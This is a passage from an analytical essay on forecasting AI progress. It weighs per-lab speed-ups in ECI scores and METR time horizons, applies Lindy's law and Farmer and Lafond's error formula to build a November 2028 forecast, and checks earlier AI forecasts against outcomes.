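But the explanation does not fully account for 2026. Suppose that before the break, pretraining supplied 2 of ECI's 15 points a year and better use of tokens supplied 13. If pretraining then sped up sevenfold, it would supply 14 points a year. ECI could keep rising at the same rate only if the gains from better use of tokens fell from 13 points a year to 1 at about the same time. That would be a strange coincidence unless one change caused the other. For example, a company with limited staff and chips might have moved both from reinforcement learning to pretraining. A given fall in loss may also add less to ECI than it used to, or the benefits of better base models may take time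 to show. METR describes its explanation as a possibility, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

### One speed-up per lab

The frontier trend combines models from several companies, which may change pace at different times. nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 speed-up in ECI came from OpenAI, which then overtook its rivals and set the frontier. Anthropic's models show no break that year, but their progress sped up by about as much in late 2025, and Anthropic took the lead. On this account, each company's pace roughly doubled once.

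Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. The rates below use only the first and last model of each period.

| Company | From | To | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (September 2024) | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |

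The timing fits nostalgebraist's account, but the sizes of the increases fit less well, since OpenAI's rate rose far more than twofold, from a very low base. But GPT-4's score is uncertain by almost 5 points either way, so OpenAI's early rate could have been as high as 6. Anthropic's rate rose by a factor of 1.7, or 1.4 if the last period ends with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

A forecaster who sees only the frontier will miss a speedup by a company that is behind until that company takes the lead. Anthropic was about 3 points behind in late September 2025 and took the lead only in June 2026, so a break in its own scores would not have shown up in the frontier for eight months. The frontier can also bend upward when a faster-growing company takes the lead, even if no company has changed its pace.

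nostalgebraist's main question is why the two breaks should have different causes. Almost everyone attributes OpenAI's to reinforcement learning for reasoning. Many people now attribute Anthropic's to AI doing part of the research, an explanation that nobody proposed for OpenAI's in 2024. If Anthropic simply scaled up the same kind of training a year later, its speed-up says little about whether AI is accelerating research.

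Anthropic was not a year late in building a reasoning model, which is an objection to this account. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points higher than Anthropic's best model four months earlier. Growth then slowed to 9 points a year until September. That looks like a jump from the introduction of reasoning, followed by a separate speed-up after September. nostalgebraist could reply that introducing reasoning is different from training it at large scale. We can't use public scores to decide between these accounts, because they don't show how much reinforcement learning each model received.

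Part of Anthropic's break may also be a jump. METR compared slopes on the company's own version of the index and estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a main estimate of 1.9 times. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a sudden rise at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the data well. METR had ruled out a jump with no change of slope, but dprkay's version has both. Allowing for the jump removes about 30% of the speed-up in METR's main estimate. dprkay left out the smaller Sonnet models and had to guess which unnamed model was Mythos, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

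### A new rate or a one-time jump

A jump and a faster rate look alike at first, because both put the newest models above the old line. Only growth after the jump can separate them, and the time this takes depends on volatility. If a random walk has a volatility of $K$ and its drift rises by $\Delta\mu$, then after $T$ years the extra growth is $\Delta\mu\,T$ and the noise is $K\sqrt{T}$. The extra growth reaches twice the noise after

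$$T = \left(\frac{2K}{\Delta\mu}\right)^2 \text{ years}.$$

A time horizon that doubles every 7 months has a drift of 1.19. If that drift doubles and the volatility is 0.50, the forecaster needs 8.5 months of data to confirm the break. If the drift rises by only half, the wait is 2.8 years. Halving the size of the speed-up makes the wait four times as long, so a forecaster can confirm a large break within a year but may not confirm a modest one before the next change. The formula understates the wait, because it assumes that the forecaster knows the old drift and the date of the break. The wait is measured from after the jump, since the jump would otherwise count as growth.

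Knowing what caused an apparent speedup can help us judge sooner whether it will last. Some causes produce only a limited gain, because a backlog runs out or because a new stage of training can grow faster than the rest of the budget for only a few years. A lasting increase in the rate of progress needs a cause that continues, such as research output that keeps rising.

If the speed-up comes from longer reasoning, the cost of each answer helps show whether it can last. A comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests comparing how fast inference costs and the time horizon double. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months and the cost of completing a task at the horizon doubles every 5 months, the cost per hour of human work replaced is falling, and developers can afford to continue. If the cost doubles every 2 months, it grows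 eightfold in half a year while the horizon grows only 3.3-fold. Progress of that kind has to slow when AI becomes as expensive as the people it replaces.

Progress at other companies can also help distinguish between rival explanations. If Anthropic's speed-up came from a method that OpenAI already had, OpenAI's rate should not change. If it came from AI assistance with research, every company with similar models should speed up soon after, including those that had already adopted reasoning. Finding the same break at several companies would be stronger evidence than finding it on several benchmarks for one company, because benchmarks share tasks and their scores tend to rise together.

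The most useful step is to write down, before the next models arrive, what each explanation predicts. The table lists these predictions for the year starting in December 2026.

| Measure | If the speed-up was a one-time gain | If the faster rate continues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falls by about 0.05 | Falls by about 0.16 |
| Anthropic's best ECI score | Rises by about 13 points | Rises by 18 to 22 points |
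| METR's 50% horizon, from 40 hours | Reaches about 130 hours | Reaches about 430 hours |

The ECI predictions are the hardest to tell apart. They differ by as little as 5 points, and the uncertainty in two scores could account for most of that. The horizon predictions differ by a factor of 3.3, but METR can measure that difference only if it has enough tasks that take people several weeks. The two loss predictions differ threefold, and the loss test can't run out of tasks. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's unreleased internal model already has a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the backlog, if there was one, had not run out with Astra. The loss comparison will work only if OpenAI keeps publishing its losses on the same sample of code, with the same tokenizer or a correction for any change.

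## Turning a trend into a forecast with error bars

A trend forecast needs a starting value, a growth rate, a chance that the rate will change, and a range to cover other uncertainty. METR's time horizon is a useful example because its growth rate has already changed once and several forecasts of it can now be checked. In November 2026, METR put the best 50% horizon at about 40 hours. The goal is to forecast that horizon for November 2028.

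### Lindy's law and Gott's formula

A forecaster who knows nothing about the causes of a trend can still use its age to estimate how much longer it will last. *Lindy's law* is the rule that, without other information, a process will last about as long again as it already has. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made the idea precise in 1993.

Suppose someone looks at a trend at a random moment in its life, when it is $T$ years old. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend will end within $x$ years only if that share is greater than $T/(T+x)$, so

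$$P(\text{ends within } x \text{ years}) = 1 - \frac{T}{T+x} = \frac{x}{T+x}.$$

Scott Alexander explains the intuition with geysers in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. If a geyser last erupted 10 minutes ago, the formula gives a 60/70, or 86%, chance of an eruption in the next hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

Alexander then applies the rule to AI. Counting from 2019, the trend had lasted seven years, so the chance that it ends within two more is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. The median remaining duration is seven years, because setting $x = T$ gives exactly 50%. Alexander mistakenly describes this as how long the trend should continue "on average". The average is infinite, since the formula gives a 10% chance that the trend lasts more than 63 further years and a 1% chance of more than 693.

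The result depends heavily on when the trend began.

| Start of the trend | Age used | Chance of a change within one year | Within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 years | 13% | 22% |
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | 2.25 years | 31% | 47% |
| Steeper fall in pretraining loss, February 2026 | 10 months | 55% | 71% |

In his geyser passage, Alexander recommends dating a trend from the last time it changed shape. Epoch AI found that time horizons began growing faster when reasoning models arrived, so the rule gives a start date of 2024 rather than 2019, which roughly doubles the two-year risk. Someone who regards the 2024 change as a fluctuation within one long trend can still defend 2019. The start date is an input to the formula, so the formula can't be used to decide between them.

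Alexander uses Lindy's law mainly to shift the burden of proof to people who say that AI will never reach some worrying level. He argues that they should either present a model of what will stop it or, if they treat AI as a black box, accept Lindy's law as the default. This is a good reply to anyone who is sure that a plateau is about to begin, because even the latest start date gives the current rate a 45% chance of lasting another year. But the same start date gives it only a 29% chance of lasting two years, so the law is an equally good reply to anyone who is sure that it will last that long. The formula also counts both speedups and slowdowns as changes, so 22% is not the chance of a slowdown alone.

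### Objections to the formula

Gott's critics, including the physicist Carlton Caves, object that forecasters almost never know as little as his formula assumes. The formula gives a 90-year-old a 50% chance of reaching 180, which we reject because we know how long people live. A forecaster who knows how long other trends lasted should use that knowledge too.

There is a simple way to do so. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that the Lindy effect can appear even if the yearly chance of ending never changes, as long as nobody knows what that chance is. Each year that a trend survives is then evidence that the chance is low. Suppose earlier trends had $n$ breaks in $S$ years of observation, and the current one has gone $T$ years without a break. A standard Bayesian calculation gives

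$$P(\text{no break in } x \text{ years}) = \left(\frac{S+T}{S+T+x}\right)^n.$$

Setting $n = 1$ and $S = 0$ reduces this to Gott's formula, so a forecaster who uses Gott's formula ignores nearly all the evidence from other trends.

The technology cases described earlier had 8 breaks in about 233 years. With those numbers and $T = 7$, the chance of a break within two years is 6% instead of 22%. The cases that had recently sped up had 2 breaks in 14 years, so with $T = 2.25$ the chance is 21% instead of 47%. For AI, 6% is probably too low, because METR's trend has changed pace at least once in less than eight years.

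Another objection is that people don't choose at random when to ask how long a trend will last. They ask when it has just become striking, perhaps in its first year, or when it seems to be faltering. The trend may have most of its duration left in the first case and very little in the second.

The most important objection to using Lindy's law for AI is that several causes of a change in the trend are already visible. Training runs will probably stop getting longer around 2027, and chip supply may limit the growth of compute. But METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which Mowshowitz reads as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Alexander agrees that a good model of the process is better than Lindy's law. However, the known causes push in opposite directions and nobody can measure them well, so the formula remains useful as a check on overconfidence.

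### Four paths to November 2028

The next ingredient is the growth rate, and METR's January 2026 data show how much depends on the period used to measure it.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 300 times |

The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which gives 21-fold growth over two years. Replacing some of those tasks more than doubled the forecast. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

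The fast pace here is a doubling time of 3.6 months (110 days), midway between the two recent estimates, and the slow pace is the original 7 months. The table starts from 40 hours and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Path | Growth | Horizon in November 2028 | As working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months throughout | 102 times | 4,060 hours | 2 years |
| 3.6 months for one year, then 7 months | 33 times | 1,320 hours | 8 months |
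| Immediate return to 7 months | 11 times | 430 hours | 11 weeks |
| Stall | none | 40 hours | 1 week |

Even if growth immediately returned to the old pace, the horizon would rise from a week to nearly three months. The paths also look closer together as dates. The horizon would reach a full working year after 5.6 doublings, in July 2028 at the fast pace and in March 2030 at the slow one.

The forecast should also include a fifth path, in which growth speeds up again. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. The time horizon would then be infinite, so to get there the curve must at some point rise faster than an exponential, though not necessarily by 2028.

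Cotra gives a more specific reason to expect it. Very few tasks take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour, because people break large projects into pieces and share them out. If that always worked, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that it will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring how long a large team would need, because that time reflects a task's difficulty better when the work can be split up.

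There is also a reason to expect slower growth. Nguyen and Fithian showed that equal multiples of human time aren't always equal steps in difficulty, and there is little evidence on how difficulty rises beyond a few days of work. In METR's January set, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured rather than estimated human times.

### Error bars from the technology record

Each of those paths is a single smooth line, and real trends wander. Farmer and Lafond's error formula estimates by how much. With $m = 6$ yearly changes and a forecast $\tau = 2$ years ahead, the part of the formula that covers future shocks and the uncertain drift is 2 + 4/6 = 2.67. Its square root is 1.63. The errors follow a Student *t* distribution with $m - 1 = 5$ degrees of freedom, for which a 95% interval extends 2.57 units each way. If $K$ is the volatility, the interval on the logarithmic scale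 is therefore

$$\pm\, 2.57 \times 1.63 \times K = \pm\, 4.2K.$$

A 7-month doubling time is a drift of 1.19 a year in natural-log units. Farmer and Lafond's straight-line fit of volatility to drift then gives a volatility of $K$ = 0.02 + 0.76 × 1.19 = 0.92, while their alternative curve gives 0.57. The two estimates differ this much because no technology in the sample improved as fast, so both are extrapolations.

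METR's own series provides another estimate. These are the best horizons it had measured among models released by the end of each year.

| End of year | Best horizon | Change in the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| 2020 | 9 seconds | 1.50 |
| 2021 | 9 seconds (no new record) | 0 |
| 2022 | 36 seconds | 1.39 |
| 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.79 |
| 2024 | 38 minutes | 2.36 |
| 2025 | 6.6 hours | 2.34 |

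The standard deviation of the six changes is 0.87, almost the same as the straight line's 0.92. The match is largely a coincidence, because most of the variation in METR's series comes from two sources. METR measured no record-setting model from 2021, and growth was much faster in the last three years than in the first three. If we spread the growth from 2020 to 2022 evenly over both years and allow a different drift in each half, the volatility falls to 0.40.

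The next table shows what each value does to the forecast of 430 hours.

| Source of the volatility | Volatility | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer and Lafond's straight line | 0.92 | 47 to 4,000 hours | 9 to 20,500 hours |
| METR's yearly records, unadjusted | 0.87 | 53 to 3,500 hours | 11 to 16,600 hours |
| Farmer and Lafond's curve | 0.57 | 110 to 1,700 hours | 39 to 4,700 hours |
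| METR's yearly records, adjusted | 0.40 | 160 to 1,130 hours | 80 to 2,300 hours |

The widest 95% interval spans a factor of more than 2,000 and the narrowest a factor of 29, mainly because the rows treat trend breaks differently. The unadjusted volatility includes the speed-up as noise, so its interval allows for similar changes in future. The adjusted volatility describes how much the horizon wanders while the drift stays the same, so its interval is far too narrow unless the forecaster allows for breaks separately. A forecaster who uses the unadjusted volatility and also assigns probabilities to breaks counts the same risk twice.

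The carry-over of shocks that Farmer and Lafond added to their model would make all these intervals about 19% wider on the logarithmic scale.

Forecasters sometimes use only the uncertainty of the fitted line, which gives a much narrower range. METR's 95% interval for its original doubling time was 162 to 223 days. Extrapolating over the next two years with that interval gives 390 to 910 hours. This range covers only the uncertainty in METR's estimate of the past trend on tasks like its own, not future shocks or the chance that the trend breaks.

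Measurement error widens the error bars a little more. METR (2026) corrected its statistical model, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Even a 47% change equals only two months of progress at the fast pace.

### One combined distribution

The forecast below combines the paths and the error bars. Its weights are a judgement, and the result is an original calculation, not a published forecast.

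| Path | Weight | Central horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months for one year, then 2.4 months | 15% | 12,900 hours |
| 3.6 months throughout | 45% | 4,060 hours |
| 3.6 months for one year, then 7 months | 20% | 1,320 hours |
| Immediate return to 7 months | 15% | 430 hours |
| Stall | 5% | 40 hours |

The 45% chance of an unchanged pace is a little below the 53% that Gott's formula gives when counting from September 2024, because the formula assumes the measured rate is correct, and 3.6 months may be slightly too fast. The slower paths get more weight than the faster one because limits on money, chips and the length of training runs are better understood than the effect of AI on research.

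Each path also needs its own spread. Two years of shocks at a volatility of 0.40 give a standard deviation of 0.40 × √2 = 0.57. I set measurement error at about 0.41, slightly more than METR's January interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implies. Combining the two gives a total standard deviation of 0.70, which is a factor of two up or down. The drift needs no separate error term because the five paths already cover its uncertainty.

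| Result for November 2028 | Horizon | As working time |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 300 hours | 7 to 8 weeks |
| Median | 2,700 hours | 16 months |
| 90th percentile | 12,700 hours | 6 years |

The horizon has a 94% chance of exceeding a working month and a 59% chance of exceeding a working year. The mean is about 5,200 hours, nearly twice the median, because the fastest path raises it so much. A forecaster who reports this figure without saying it is the mean will seem far more confident of rapid progress than the distribution justifies.

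Someone more sceptical might give the five paths 5%, 20%, 25%, 40% and 10%, in the order of the table. The median then falls to 840 hours, or five months of work. The two forecasters' medians differ by a factor of about three, but each forecaster should expect errors larger than that, so one outcome in 2028 will be weak evidence of whose weights were better.

All of these numbers refer to 50% success on tasks like METR's. Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google suggests that horizons on everyday research tasks are far shorter. METR also probably couldn't measure horizons of several thousand hours, so a forecaster who wants to be scored should name a substitute in advance, such as the date when an AI first completes a specified project.

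### How earlier AI extrapolations turned out

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the AI time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance of more than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The old trend implied slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra raised that a little in case the recent speed-up was real. METR's November figure of 40 hours is at the very top of Cotra's 15-to-40-hour range.

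Cotra had already revised the forecast in March. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. That is 2.5 times METR's November figure, although METR had changed its tasks by then. The January forecast was too low, and Cotra overcorrected in March after one very uncertain result.

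Some 2025 forecasts were much too high. Commenters replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, checked the *AI 2027* scenario against results from that August. The forecast was a score of 85% on the SWE-bench coding benchmark by the end of August. The best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, which was roughly half of the forecast gain. The scenario's faster-than-exponential curve also put the 80% time horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025, but the longest that METR measured that year was 55 minutes.

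ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, described a similar disappointment. There had been reasonable arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning would bring an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress that year was about 50% faster than the historical rate, without the large jump that those arguments suggested. A model did pass 8 hours six months later.

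Plain extrapolation did well over the following year if the forecaster happened to choose the right period. The first three rows of this table repeat the earlier one-year projection from Claude Opus 4.5, but with METR's January trends and a starting value of 5.3 hours.

| Forecast | Predicted | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trend since 2019, to November 2026 | 19 hours | 40 hours | 2.1 times too low |
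| METR's trend since 2023, to November 2026 | 37 hours | 40 hours | 1.1 times too low |
| METR's trend since 2024, to November 2026 | 93 hours | 40 hours | 2.3 times too high |
| Cotra, January 2026, for the end of 2026 | 24 hours | 40 hours | 1.7 times too low |
| Cotra, March 2026, for the end of 2026 | over 100 hours | 40 hours | at least 2.5 times too high |
| *AI 2027*, 80% horizon, for the end of 2025 | 4 hours | 55 minutes | 4.4 times too high |

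The last three rows are forecasts published in advance, less than a year ahead, and they were typically off by a factor of 2.8. With a volatility of 0.40, Farmer and Lafond's formula would predict a typical one-year error of only a factor of 1.75. Matching the actual errors takes a volatility of about 0.75, which supports using wide error bars or allowing explicitly for breaks. But three forecasts, two of them by the same person, are too few to estimate the volatility precisely.

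Predicting that a trend will soon flatten has worked badly too, both for solar power and for METR's time horizon.

Forecasts of complete milestones are harder to score because most of the predicted dates haven't arrived yet. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reviews predictions based on comparing computers with the human brain, and considers their record surprisingly good. In 1988, Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Moravec's first date was clearly wrong, and the others stand out partly because they look plausible now. Tom Davidson's later model originally gave 2040. It gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms, which both improved faster than expected.

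The *AI 2027* team has also revised its model. In December 2025 it moved the model's date for full automation of coding three to five years later, mostly because of better modelling rather than new evidence about AI. One forecaster on the team had never fully trusted the earlier version and had used a median of 2030 when the model gave December 2028. The same forecaster moved the new model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes. By November 2026, as Naam notes, the group's leaders were again projecting very fast progress. Revisions of several years within about a year and a half suggest how much uncertainty a model's own output leaves out.

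### Common mistakes and their signs

| Mistake | Sign in a published forecast |
|---|---|
| Choosing the period that gives the preferred rate | It gives a doubling time without a start date, or with only one |
| Using only the uncertainty of the fitted line | The error bars come from a range of doubling times, with nothing added for shocks or breaks |
| Counting a speed-up twice | It adds a bonus for AI-assisted research to a recent trend that already includes it |
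| Overreacting to the newest model | One release moves the forecast by more than that model's own error bars could justify |
| Restarting from the old line | The forecast for next month is below a level that models have already reached |
| Treating Lindy's law as a countdown | It names a year when the trend will end instead of a chance for each year |
| Confusing the mean with the median | The "expected" horizon is far above the middle of the stated range |
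| Reading a benchmark horizon as a job description | It goes from "one-month tasks" to replacing employees without mentioning the success rate or the type of task |

Counting a speed-up twice is the hardest of these mistakes to spot, because each step can look reasonable on its own. Suppose AI assistance has already shortened the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6. If a forecaster starts from 3.6 months and then doubles the pace because "AI now speeds up research", the doubling time falls to 1.8 months, and the growth forecast over two years rises from about 100 times to about 10,000 times. Progress could accelerate further, but only if AI's contribution keeps rising from today's level, and the forecaster has to argue for that rise separately.
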